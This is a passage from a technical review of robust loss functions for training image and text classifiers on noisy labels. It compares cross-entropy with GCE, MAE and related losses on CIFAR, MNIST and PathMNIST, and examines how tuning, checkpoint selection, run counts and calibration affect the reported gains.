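Weight decay also matters, and its best value differs greatly between losses. On CIFAR-10, Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose 0.005 for cross-entropy and 0.0001 for NCE plus reverse cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 with the cosine schedule, they chose 0.001 and 0.00001 respectively. Kurucu and colleagues used 0.0001 for every loss on CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 on CIFAR-100, the same values that Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose for the combined loss. Both groups trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with a cosine schedule, so we can compare their settings on that dataset.

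| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | Cross-entropy | NCE + reverse cross-entropy | *Difference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, one weight decay for all | 58.04 | 85.24 | *27.2* |
| 40%, weight decay tuned per loss | 69.69 | 86.03 | *16.3* |
| 60%, one weight decay for all | 38.74 | 78.29 | *39.6* |
| 60%, weight decay tuned per loss | 51.88 | 79.89 | *28.0* |

In these figures, the robust loss's lead shrinks by 11 or 12 points when cross-entropy gets its own weight decay. Some of that drop may come from the optimiser, because Kurucu and colleagues used Adam and Lemire Paquin and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent. But the robust loss had the same weight decay in both papers and its results barely changed, so the optimiser probably isn't the main reason.

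There is a theoretical reason to expect weight decay to help. Cross-entropy behaves like the symmetric unhinged loss when the logits are nearly equal, and small weights keep them closer together. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that, for a simple feedforward network, the classifier that minimises cross-entropy has an average unhinged loss within

$$R^2\,\beta\,c^{2(l-1)}\,r^2$$

of the lowest possible value. Here $R$ limits the size of the inputs, $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss curves, $c$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, $l$ is the number of layers, and $r$ limits the product of the layers' weight norms. As $r$ shrinks, the two losses lead to increasingly similar results. In a real deep network $r$ is large, so the bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. (Ordinary amounts of weight decay don't prevent memorisation, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues'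 ImageNet experiments showed.)

Label smoothing changes the target instead. It moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability from the label to all classes equally, so cross-entropy's pull on the labelled logit becomes

$$1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{C}-p_y$$

With a hundred classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gradient on the logit of a label with predicted probability 0.001 has magnitude 0.90, compared with 0.999 without smoothing. Mild smoothing therefore does little to reduce the effect of a wrong label with low predicted probability, though it stops the predicted probability of any label from reaching 1. Englesson and Azizpour included label smoothing in their search for settings but published no score for it.

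They did test bootstrapping, a related method that mixes the given label with the network's own prediction. On CIFAR-100, it raised cross-entropy's accuracy from 44.42% to 53.80% at 60% symmetric noise, and from 49.45% to 64.67% at 40% asymmetric noise, 13 points above GCE. On CIFAR-10, it added less than two points at the same noise rates.

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, so the network is rarely trained on the same picture twice, which makes wrong labels harder to memorize. Englesson and Azizpour added two strong kinds to the usual crops and flips: RandAugment, which applies random distortions, and Cutout, which blanks out a square. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the two together raised GCE's accuracy on clean validation images from 58.0% to 70.8% and that of NCE plus reverse cross-entropy from 61.7% to 68.5%, putting GCE ahead.

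Englesson and Azizpour didn't repeat this test with cross-entropy, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest that it also benefits. At a nominal 60% symmetric noise (54% of labels actually wrong), their cross-entropy baseline reached 81.99%, compared with 50.12% for Staats and colleagues, who probably used the same noise recipe. GCE's lead over cross-entropy was 7.4 points in Englesson and Azizpour's results and 28.8 in Staats and colleagues'. Englesson and Azizpour also tuned the learning rate and weight decay, so the difference can't be attributed to augmentation alone.

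Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. *DivideMix* and an extended version of early-learning regularization both use it, along with a second network and other additions, so their scores don't show how much mixup alone would improve cross-entropy's results.

### Unequal tuning and borrowed baselines

New losses usually get more tuning than old ones. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tried five values of $q$ for SGCE, five of $\alpha$ for α-MAE, and five weight decays. If they tried every combination, they had 25 chances to find a good setting for each new loss and five for cross-entropy.

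Even a comparison designed to be fair has this problem. Englesson and Azizpour gave every loss the same search over learning rates and weight decays at 40% noise. They then tuned each robust loss's own settings separately for every kind and rate of noise, trying five values of $q$ for GCE. Cross-entropy has no such settings, so its search ended earlier. On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, its best learning rate and weight decay were the highest values searched, 0.4 and 0.0001, so better ones may lie outside the range. They could have tried stronger regularisation for cross-entropy while tuning the other losses' own settings.

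Ou and Zhang took their noisy cross-entropy scores on CIFAR-100 from Zhou and colleagues, which saved computing time but tied the baseline to another group's training choices. At 80% symmetric noise, Ou and Zhang's stretched MAE scored 24.44%, more than three times the copied baseline of 7.59%. Cross-entropy reached 21.70% at the same noise rate under the one-step schedule of Lemire Paquin and colleagues. Stretched MAE might also improve under that schedule, but the threefold advantage clearly depends on a weak baseline.

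Copied loss settings cause a similar problem. Reverse cross-entropy is a multiple of MAE, so adding either one to NCE gives the same loss with different weights. Kurucu and colleagues took these weights from earlier papers, and the two settings scored 36.45% and 53.20% on CIFAR-100 at 40% symmetric noise, a gap of about 17 points.

The accuracy of plain cross-entropy can vary widely between experiments. Mizrahi and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, reproduced a gradient-clipping study that had proposed a version of cross-entropy with a limit on its slope for improbable labels. In their MNIST runs, plain cross-entropy did better than it had in the original study. It averaged 98.0% accuracy at 60% symmetric noise, compared with 58.9% in the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues and 66.73% in those of Kurucu and colleagues.

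MAE reached 97.14% in the latter experiments, 30 points above the paper's own cross-entropy baseline but about one point below the reproduction's cross-entropy baseline. The networks differ, but so does the length of training (20 epochs in the reproduction, 50 in the other experiments), which can be shortened without changing the loss function.

### Do robust losses need less tuning?

If cross-entropy needs the right stopping point, weight decay and schedule to cope with wrong labels, and a robust loss doesn't, the robust loss is still useful, because people with noisy data often don't know the noise rate and have no clean labels for tuning.

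Some of the evidence suggests that the performance of these losses doesn't depend heavily on the training settings. GCE's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST hardly depended on when training stopped, and NCE plus reverse cross-entropy did about equally well on CIFAR-10 with two different optimisers. Zhang and Sabuncu used $q=0.7$ for all their datasets and noise rates, which makes it a serviceable default for GCE, but it stops working with a thousand classes.

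NCE plus MAE was more sensitive to the learning rate than cross-entropy when Staats and colleagues tested both on clean CIFAR-10 labels. Cross-entropy's accuracy stayed between 54.4% and 55.7% as the learning rate rose twentyfold, from 0.0005 to 0.01. NCE plus MAE scored 53.5% at 0.001 but only 16.6% at 0.003, partly because the recommended settings multiply MAE by 20, which makes the gradients much larger. A user who swaps this loss into existing training code without lowering the learning rate may get a much worse classifier, even if every label is correct.

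The fractional loss of Kurucu and colleagues is the most direct attempt to eliminate tuning, and the network learns sensible values of $\mu$. On CIFAR-10 with noise rates of 60% and 80%, $\mu$ approached 1, where the loss reduces to MAE, and it fell towards zero on clean labels. Learning $\mu$ adds about 36% to training time compared with cross-entropy, which is less than a single extra tuning run would add.

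But the claim that the fractional loss works "without the need for manual hyperparameter tuning" is too strong. Kurucu and colleagues chose the starting value of $\mu$, 0.5, after trying five values on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise. Starting at 0 or 0.25 hurt accuracy because $\mu$ rose too slowly. They also gave $\mu$ its own learning rate, 100 times the network's, held $\mu$ fixed for the first five epochs, and used a different weight decay for each dataset. To show that other losses depend on tuning, they ran them with settings already known to be bad. The fractional loss also does worse from a bad starting value, so this test doesn't show that it depends less on tuning than the others.

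The fairer test is against GCE with its default $q=0.7$, which Kurucu and colleagues also left unchanged on every dataset.

| Symmetric noise | CIFAR-10, GCE | CIFAR-10, fractional | CIFAR-100, GCE | CIFAR-100, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.87 | 91.70 | 66.41 | 70.59 |
| 20% | 89.07 | 89.37 | 64.80 | 66.94 |
| 40% | 83.01 | 86.13 | 58.99 | 59.15 |
| 60% | 66.06 | 79.38 | 44.79 | 45.19 |
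| 80% | 36.50 | 57.32 | 22.41 | 25.91 |

On CIFAR-10, the fractional loss is clearly better at high noise rates, where a fixed compromise should perform poorly. On CIFAR-100 at 40 and 60% noise, learning $\mu$ gains less than half a point over using a fixed value chosen in 2018, well within the variation between runs. The fractional loss's MNIST results are harder to trust. It scored 99.97% after training on clean labels, but a perfect classifier should score only about 99.85% if 0.15% of the test labels are wrong, as Northcutt and colleagues estimated.

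Kurucu and colleagues used one optimiser and one kind of schedule. Their results show that the fractional loss can adapt to the amount of symmetric noise, but not that it would keep its lead under a different schedule. In experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, GCE gained 17 points when the schedule changed.

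## How are the reported checkpoint and settings chosen?

Training a network for 300 epochs produces 300 versions of it, one per epoch, and a paper usually reports the accuracy of only one. Researchers choose that version by one of four rules. Last accuracy comes from the end of training, sometimes averaged over the final few epochs. Best accuracy is the highest score the network reached on the clean test set at any epoch. The other two rules report test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out validation images. One uses clean validation labels, and the other uses labels as noisy as the training labels. Best accuracy and selection on clean validation labels both require clean data, so someone who has only noisy data can't use them.

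### Best and last accuracy

*DivideMix* reports both best and last accuracy for each method it tests on CIFAR, where "last" is the average over the final ten epochs. The noise is symmetric, and the stated rate includes labels randomly redrawn as the correct class, so at 80% noise on CIFAR-10, 72% of labels are wrong.

| Dataset, nominal noise | Cross-entropy, best | Cross-entropy, last | DivideMix, best | DivideMix, last | *Lead by best* | *Lead by last* |
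|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.8 | 82.7 | 96.1 | 95.7 | *9.3* | *13.0* |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.4 | 57.9 | 94.6 | 94.4 | *15.2* | *36.5* |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9 | 26.1 | 93.2 | 92.9 | *30.3* | *66.8* |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 46.7 | 37.3 | 74.6 | 74.2 | *27.9* | *36.9* |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9 | 8.8 | 60.2 | 59.6 | *40.3* | *50.8* |

On CIFAR-10 at 50% and 80% noise, more than half of the lead over cross-entropy in last accuracy comes from cross-entropy's decline after its peak. On CIFAR-100, the decline accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of the lead.

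The rule can also change which method scores higher. At 50% noise on CIFAR-10, Co-teaching+, in which two networks pick training examples for each other, has a best accuracy of 85.7%, below mixup's 87.1%. Its last accuracy is 84.1%, above mixup's 77.6%.

Best accuracy is the highest test accuracy a method reaches during training, however briefly it lasts. Mixup reached 87.1%, but knowing when to stop training to get that result required the clean test labels. A loss that climbs to 86% and stays there doesn't require them to choose a stopping point, yet it ranks lower under this rule. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set therefore favours losses whose accuracy peaks early and then falls, usually including cross-entropy.

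A smaller bias affects every method. Suppose accuracy has levelled off but still varies from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 100 independent readings will then be about 0.75 points above the average, and larger fluctuations would raise it further. This effect may fully explain DivideMix's own gaps of 0.2 to 0.6 points between best and last accuracy.

Last accuracy depends on the chosen number of epochs, so it may be less safe than it looks. In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) remark that researchers generally set this number by watching when test accuracy becomes stable. If they do, even last accuracy makes some use of the clean test labels.

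Zhang and Sabuncu used different rules for choosing the checkpoint in two experiments on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. With a ResNet-34 and a checkpoint chosen on noisy validation labels, GCE scored 87.13% and MAE 67.00%. With a shallow network, no data augmentation and the last of 100 epochs, MAE scored 74.31% and GCE 64.79%. They attribute GCE's low score to overfitting that began long before the final epoch. Because the network also changed, the reversal can't be attributed to the checkpoint rule alone.

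### Early stopping without clean labels

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) give a cleaner comparison in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained a 28-layer wide ResNet for 200 epochs and set aside 5,000 noisy examples for validation. For each loss, they report the accuracy of the last checkpoint and of the one that agreed best with the noisy validation labels. They use the truncated version of GCE. The CIFAR-10 figures below are averages of three runs.

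| CIFAR-10 noise | Cross-entropy, last | Cross-entropy, selected | GCE, last | GCE, selected | *GCE's lead, last* | *GCE's lead, selected* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 86.30 | 93.63 | 95.02 | 94.81 | *8.7* | *1.2* |
| 40% symmetric | 74.18 | 90.09 | 92.72 | 92.53 | *18.5* | *2.4* |
| 60% symmetric | 59.15 | 82.48 | 86.99 | 87.11 | *27.8* | *4.6* |
| 40% asymmetric | 79.47 | 89.07 | 82.41 | 87.60 | *2.9* | *−1.5* |

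At 40% symmetric noise, early stopping improved the cross-entropy result by 16 points without using any clean labels. GCE still outperformed cross-entropy under symmetric noise, but lost most of its lead.

On CIFAR-100 at 60% symmetric noise, the same procedure raised cross-entropy's accuracy from 38.25% to 57.94%. GCE reached only 24.22%, although Zhang and Sabuncu got 54.04% with the truncated loss at that noise rate. Something in this setup evidently didn't suit GCE, so I would not use that row to compare the losses.

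Chen and colleagues then trained a second network on the labels predicted by the selected one. With cross-entropy throughout, this gave 93.76% on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise and 63.69% on CIFAR-100 at 60%. Selection did not always help. With no augmentation and 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the selected checkpoint scored 41.20% and the last one 42.31%.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports results under three of the rules side by side. The table compares cross-entropy with symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) and Co-teaching on one of the paper's datasets, PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue from colorectal cancer slides. The results are again averages of three runs.

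| PathMNIST noise | Method | Best on test set | Noisy validation | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | Cross-entropy | 94.40 | 91.34 | 84.01 |
| 20% symmetric | SCE | 94.94 | 94.42 | 90.94 |
| 50% symmetric | Cross-entropy | 93.82 | 92.99 | 52.25 |
| 50% symmetric | SCE | 94.60 | 94.31 | 58.84 |
| 50% symmetric | Co-teaching | 92.78 | 87.67 | 82.79 |
| 50% instance-dependent | Cross-entropy | 76.63 | 76.34 | 56.54 |
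| 50% instance-dependent | SCE | 90.36 | 90.35 | 56.23 |

At 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching beats cross-entropy by 30 points at the end of training but loses to it by 5 when the checkpoint is chosen using noisy validation labels. Under instance-dependent noise, final accuracy instead understates the advantage of SCE, which leads cross-entropy by 14 points at the earlier checkpoints but has no lead at the end of training.

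Selecting a checkpoint with noisy labels also makes the results somewhat more random. For cross-entropy at 20% noise, the standard deviation between runs was 0.37 points for the best accuracy and 3.34 points for the selected checkpoint's accuracy. With about 10,000 validation labels, sampling error alone should not cause that much variation, so the validation and test images may also differ.

### What a noisy validation set can detect

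Under symmetric noise, it is easy to work out how well a classifier with clean accuracy $a$ will agree with noisy labels. When it is right, it agrees with the label if the label has not changed, which has probability $1-\eta$. When it is wrong, it agrees only if the label happens to have changed to the class it chose, which has probability $\eta/(C-1)$. Its noisy accuracy is therefore

$$\tilde a = (1-\eta)\,a + \frac{\eta}{C-1}(1-a) = \frac{\eta}{C-1} + \lambda a, \qquad \lambda = 1-\frac{\eta C}{C-1}$$

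This is a straight line in $a$ with slope $\lambda$, the same factor by which noise shrinks a symmetric loss. As long as $\lambda$ is positive, a better classifier has a higher expected noisy accuracy. But noise shrinks the differences in accuracy between classifiers, and the sampling error does not shrink nearly as much.

With ten classes and 80% noise, $\lambda$ is 0.11, so a 2-point difference in clean accuracy becomes 0.22 points. A classifier with 60% clean accuracy agrees with 15.6% of the noisy labels. On 5,000 examples, the standard error of that figure is

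$$\sqrt{\frac{0.156\times 0.844}{5000}} \approx 0.0051$$

or 0.51 points. If the two classifiers had separate validation sets, the standard error of their difference would be 0.72 points, more than three times the difference itself.

Testing both on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference, because images on which they give the same answer cancel out. Suppose the first is right and the second wrong on 6% of images, and the reverse holds on 4%. Only that 10% can contribute to the difference, and the noisy label matches one of the two answers on just 29% of those images. The standard error falls to 0.24 points, about the size of the difference. You would need roughly 23,000 noisy labels for the difference to reach two standard errors. With clean labels, the difference would be about four and a half standard errors on the original 5,000 images.

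A large drop in accuracy is much easier to detect. If memorisation lowers a network's clean accuracy by 30 points, its noisy accuracy falls by 3.3 points, which is well over four standard errors even without pairing. So you can use noisy validation labels to stop training before a large decline, but they are nearly useless for choosing between two good settings at 80% noise.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, $1-\eta$, if the noise depends only on the class and examples in each class keep their true label more often than they get any particular wrong one. They also bound how far measured noisy accuracy can exceed its true value. With 1,000 validation examples, the difference is at most 4.8 points with 99% probability.

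This bound is tight only for noisy accuracy, though they call it "very tight". Their conversion to clean accuracy divides the gap by the smallest difference between the probability that a label stays correct and the probability that it flips to a particular wrong class. At 80% symmetric noise with ten classes, that difference is 0.11, so a 4.8-point gap in noisy accuracy becomes 43 points in clean accuracy. The bound also applies to one classifier fixed in advance, but early stopping selects the best of hundreds of checkpoints.

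### When noisy validation picks the wrong model

The theorem establishes which classifier ranks first, but under asymmetric noise it doesn't guarantee the order of the others. Mistaking an example of class $i$ for class $j$ lowers its expected noisy accuracy by $T_{ii}-T_{ij}$, where $T$ is the transition matrix. Under symmetric noise, this reduction is the same for every mistake. With 40% flips on CIFAR-10, it is 0.2 for calling a truck an automobile and 1 for calling a frog a ship. The same imbalance occurs under MAE.

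A classifier that labels every truck as an automobile and makes no other mistakes has a clean accuracy of 90% and a noisy accuracy of 78%. Another, whose only mistakes are labelling 30% of frogs as ships, has a clean accuracy of 97% and a noisy accuracy of 77%. Choosing between them by noisy validation accuracy would therefore favour the worse classifier, even with unlimited noisy labels.

When the noise rate is so high that the true label is no longer the most likely one, $\lambda$ turns negative and the ranking reverses. With nine classes, the limit is 88.9%. The PathMNIST experiments include 90% symmetric noise, which is just over the limit if the replacement labels always came from the other eight classes, but the description of the noise leaves this unclear. CoDis, another method that trains two networks together, averaged 24.53% accuracy at its best epochs, but the checkpoints picked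 using the noisy validation set averaged 2.26%, well below the roughly 11% expected from guessing.

Errors that follow the content of an example cause trouble at lower rates too, because a model can learn them and repeat them on new examples. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark with real labelling errors, measures how often a model predicts the same wrong label that a mislabelled validation example carries. These matches raise accuracy on the noisy validation set even though the predictions are wrong. How much harm this does depends on the errors, however. In the PathMNIST experiments with 50% instance-dependent noise, using noisy validation labels lost at most 0.3 points for cross-entropy and SCE.

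### Settings that depend on the answer

Choosing a loss's settings raises the same problem as choosing a checkpoint. Chen and colleagues say that many CIFAR-10 experiments tune on the 10,000 clean test images.

Other experiments choose settings according to the noise rate. *DivideMix* changes the weight it gives to images whose labels it has discarded. On CIFAR-10, this weight is 0 at 20% noise, 25 at 50% and 80%, and 50 at 90%. On CIFAR-100, it is 25 at 20% noise and 150 at the higher rates. At 90% noise, *DivideMix* also raises the threshold for trusting a label from 0.5 to 0.6. Chen and colleagues gave Co-teaching a 60-epoch warm-up only at 60% symmetric and 40% asymmetric noise. Ma, Hou and colleagues point out that methods like these, which select examples, typically need to know the noise rate in advance.

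A user can find an upper limit on the noise rate $\eta$ from noisy labels alone. Under the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem, no classifier's accuracy on noisy labels can exceed $1-\eta$, so if a network matches 55% of held-out noisy labels, the noise rate is at most about 45%. A poor network gives a looser limit.

The choice of settings can change a loss's accuracy by about 50 points. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, Ou and Zhang got 59.62% from the asymmetric loss AUL with one pair of settings and 8.67% with another. For AGCE, the two scores were 51.33% and 3.82%. A noisy validation set would catch failures this large. Even at 80% symmetric noise with a hundred classes, a 51-point gap in clean accuracy would appear as a gap of about 10 points in noisy accuracy. But a noisy validation set could not reliably identify the settings that add the last point or two, which is often the margin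 by which new losses beat old ones. When a paper has tuned a loss separately at each noise rate with clean labels, someone who has only noisy data may be unable to reproduce a lead that small.

### What three runs can establish

Most of these comparisons rest on three to five runs. With three runs per loss, a difference must exceed about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, assuming that scores are roughly normal with equal variance for both losses. The CIFAR-100 results of Kurucu and colleagues for GCE and their fractional loss illustrate this.

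| Symmetric noise | GCE | Fractional loss | *Difference* | *Difference needed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.80 ± 0.20 | 66.94 ± 0.29 | *2.14* | *0.6* |
| 40% | 58.99 ± 0.87 | 59.15 ± 0.98 | *0.16* | *2.1* |
| 60% | 44.79 ± 0.66 | 45.19 ± 1.50 | *0.40* | *2.6* |
| 80% | 22.41 ± 1.05 | 25.91 ± 0.51 | *3.50* | *1.9* |

The last column assumes that the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations between runs. The fractional loss is ahead at 20 and 80% noise, and the two losses tie at 40 and 60%. As a rule of thumb, a difference must be at least about 2.3 standard deviations to be established with three runs, 1.5 with five and 0.9 with ten. In a table with seven losses and many noise rates, a few differences will also pass this test by chance.

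Standard deviations computed from three runs are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the printed figure to six times it, so a printed ± 0.09 does not guarantee that the method is stable.

The spread in results also depends on what changes between runs. Zhang and Sabuncu drew new starting weights and new wrong labels for each of their five runs, so their spread reflects both. It doesn't reflect differences in the schedule, the network or the tuning, which can change cross-entropy's results by 20 points between papers.

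A reported mean can also be far from the accuracy of any single run. For NCE plus MAE on CIFAR-100 at 60% symmetric noise, Kurucu and colleagues report 15.21 ± 24.61. One run near 43.6% and two at 1%, which is chance level, would produce those figures. At 80% noise they report 5.90 ± 8.48, which fits one run near 15.7% and two at 1%. If that is what happened, the average of 15% is a poor measure of how well the loss handles wrong labels, and the useful finding is that training failed outright in two runs out of three. Reporting all three scores would show whether this happened and take hardly any more space.

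## What does accuracy under 60 or 80 percent noise show about a loss?

In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, α-MAE reached 62.08% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 32.59%. A network that had memorised nearly all the wrong labels could hardly have reached 62%. Baygorrea and Gomes's network memorised nearly all of them at the same noise rate and ended at 20%, even on MNIST, which is much easier. The α-MAE score therefore supports only the claim that, with this network, schedule and noise recipe, a network trained with α-MAE kept learning from the correct labels without memorising most of the wrong ones.

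Accuracy under 60 or 80 percent noise does not show that α-MAE is also the better choice when few labels are wrong, or that users can trust its probabilities. For several robust losses, other evidence suggests the opposite.

### Winners at high noise and at low noise

We can check this by ranking, for each kind and rate of noise, the ten losses that Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested under their cosine schedule. The table compares the ranking at 80% symmetric noise with four others. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. With only ten losses, a correlation below about 0.65 could be chance.

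| Correlation with the ranking at 80% symmetric noise | No added noise | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.03 | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.03 |

On CIFAR-100, the ranking of losses by accuracy at 80% noise predicts the ranking at 40% well, but does not predict the ranking on clean labels. Cross-entropy has the highest accuracy on clean labels, 77.25%. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) effectively ties with it at 76.37%, and the other eight losses trail by at least 2.6 points.

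The weaker correlation between accuracy at 40% and 80% noise on CIFAR-10 is almost entirely due to SCE. It comes second at 40% noise with 87.85% accuracy and last at 80% with 22.43%, ten points below cross-entropy, even though Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned its weight decay at 80% noise. Without SCE, the correlation would be 0.93.

Someone choosing a loss needs to know the noise rate at which the robust losses overtake cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, α-MAE trails cross-entropy by 3.3 points on clean labels and leads by 18.2 at 40% symmetric noise. If the gap changed linearly between those rates, the two would be equally accurate at about 6% noise. The same calculation gives 13% for the active negative loss and 26% for GCE. These estimates are rough because the experiments include no rates between 0 and 40%. The GCE estimate is probably too high, because GCE's weight decay came from the 80%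 runs and its clean score of 61.37% is well below the 70.14% that Ou and Zhang got.

The same crossover appears outside image classification. In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026), GCE with $q=0.7$ did worse than cross-entropy on one network when the labels were clean or nearly clean, and better at 20% noise.

The better loss can also depend on the noise rate when the goal is to find the wrong labels. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, trained networks on corrupted labels and used their predictions to flag suspicious ones. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels flagged. On MNIST, cross-entropy beat GCE at 10% noise (0.969 against 0.957) and lost to it at 40% (0.973 against 0.987). GCE was ahead at both noise rates on a second measure, which averages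 the share of wrong labels flagged and the share of correct labels left unflagged. At 10% noise, GCE apparently caught more of the errors but also flagged more correct labels.

Pellegrino and colleagues also tested a version of cross-entropy that ignores any label whose predicted probability is below a cutoff. On MNIST, the cutoff with the best F1 rose from 0.005 at 10% noise to 0.04 at 40%. We would expect this if ignoring doubtful labels does some harm, since at low noise most of them are correct labels for difficult images.

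### Symmetric noise is a poor guide to asymmetric noise

The SGCE loss ranks first on CIFAR-100 at 80% symmetric noise and eighth at 40% asymmetric noise. Cross-entropy goes from eighth to first, with 45.49%. The active negative loss is only 0.08 points behind, far less than the variation between runs. (Under the one-step schedule, four of the five robust losses retested beat cross-entropy.)

Even under the cosine schedule, some robust losses beat cross-entropy at lower rates of asymmetric noise. α-MAE leads it by 4.6 points at 20% noise, and the active negative loss leads it by 4.4 points at 30%. The advantage disappears as the flip rate approaches one half, where the true label stops being the most common.

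With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the true label is still about 25 times as common as any particular wrong one. With 40% flips to a single wrong class, it is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong label, so by this measure the 80% noise is milder. This measure can matter more than the number of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, MAE scored 77.27% with 60% symmetric noise, where 30,000 training labels are wrong, but 66.56% with 30% asymmetric noise, where only 7,500 are. Cross-entropy did worse with the symmetric noise, scoring 51.88% compared with 81.08% with the asymmetric noise.

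### Right answers with the wrong confidence

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. A doctor or an automated system that acts on the probability itself also needs the classifier to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, proved that neither of the main types of loss guarantees this under symmetric noise, even with unlimited data. A strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy leads to the noisy label probabilities. If $g_i$ is the probability that an image really belongs to class $i$, the probability that it carries that label after corruption is

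$$w_i = \lambda g_i + \frac{\eta}{C-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is again $1-\eta C/(C-1)$. This keeps the classes in the same order but brings their probabilities closer together. A symmetric loss such as MAE leads instead to complete confidence in the likeliest class, however doubtful the image.

Suppose a ten-class dataset contains a group of blurry pictures that all look alike, 70% of them cats and 30% dogs. The best possible classifier calls every one a cat and is right 70% of the time. The table shows how confident a classifier trained with each loss would be in "cat", given unlimited data.

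| Symmetric noise | Really cats | Cross-entropy | GCE, $q=0.7$ | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

All nine classifiers have the same accuracy, but only the one trained with cross-entropy on clean labels is calibrated. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy on noisy labels are far too underconfident, while those trained with MAE are overconfident at every noise level. Classifiers trained with GCE go from overconfident to underconfident as the noise increases.

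Anyone who knows the noise rate can undo the noise's effect on cross-entropy's probabilities by solving the formula for $g_i$. At 40% noise, $(0.433-0.044)/0.556$ recovers the original 0.70. MAE's output can't be converted back, because it would be 1.00 whether 60% or 99% of the pictures were cats. This is a reason to prefer cross-entropy when the probabilities matter, even where MAE is more accurate.

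(Papers on losses also use the term "classification-calibrated", as Jana and Ghosh do for theirs. It means only that minimising the expected loss puts the likeliest class first. It does not mean that the probabilities are right.)

Real networks can depart from this picture because they train on limited data and may become very confident if they memorise wrong labels. But some experiments show the predicted loss of confidence. Olmin and Lindsten trained a small network with early stopping on a two-class toy problem. With 20% of the labels flipped, its accuracy on clean data was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% without noise, but its predictions were visibly less certain.

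*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the effect in a larger classifier. With the original labels, average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With symmetric noise, it was below accuracy by 4.6 points at 10% noise, 12.3 at 20%, and 24.3 at 40%. Each noisy result comes from one run. The corrupted labels also had a second effect, because the training program used some of them to adjust the final probabilities.

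Expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, can hide such a change because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In these experiments it improved slightly, from 7.0% without added noise to 6.4% at 10% noise, while the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident.

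The most accurate loss can also have the worst calibration. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* reports the following average errors over three runs.

| Calibration error | No added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| GCE | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| SCE | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

At 20% noise, GCE had the highest accuracy (46.2%) and the largest calibration error. An experiment with three losses is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that accuracy and calibration are "not jointly attainable".

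*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of GCE that is accurate and better calibrated under label noise. It replaces the softmax with a function matched to $q$, which makes the loss convex in the logits and so easier to minimise. But the formula for the resulting classifier still raises class probabilities to the power $1/(1-q)$, which exaggerates them as much as ordinary GCE does. The better calibration therefore probably comes from how the network trains, not from the solution that minimises the loss.

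Adjusting the confidence afterwards is a common remedy, but doing it with noisy validation labels introduces a new error. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the images where its confidence is 0.9. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, its predictions will match only 72% of the labels. It will then look overconfident by 18 points, and adjusting for this would make a well-calibrated classifier underconfident. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes first using the noise rate to estimate the true accuracy in each confidence group. This requires knowing only the average noise in a group, not which labels are wrong. However, the estimate involves dividing by $\lambda$, which magnifies sampling error, especially at high noise rates.

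### The theorem and the score

High accuracy from a symmetric loss at 80% noise may seem to confirm the symmetry theorem. Olmin and Lindsten tested this on MNIST, using a one-hidden-layer network and symmetric noise at 30% and 50%. With cross-entropy, the network fitted nearly all of its training labels within 500 epochs, and its test accuracy fell. When they trained it with MAE from random starting weights, it levelled off with high test accuracy, much as one might expect from the theorem.

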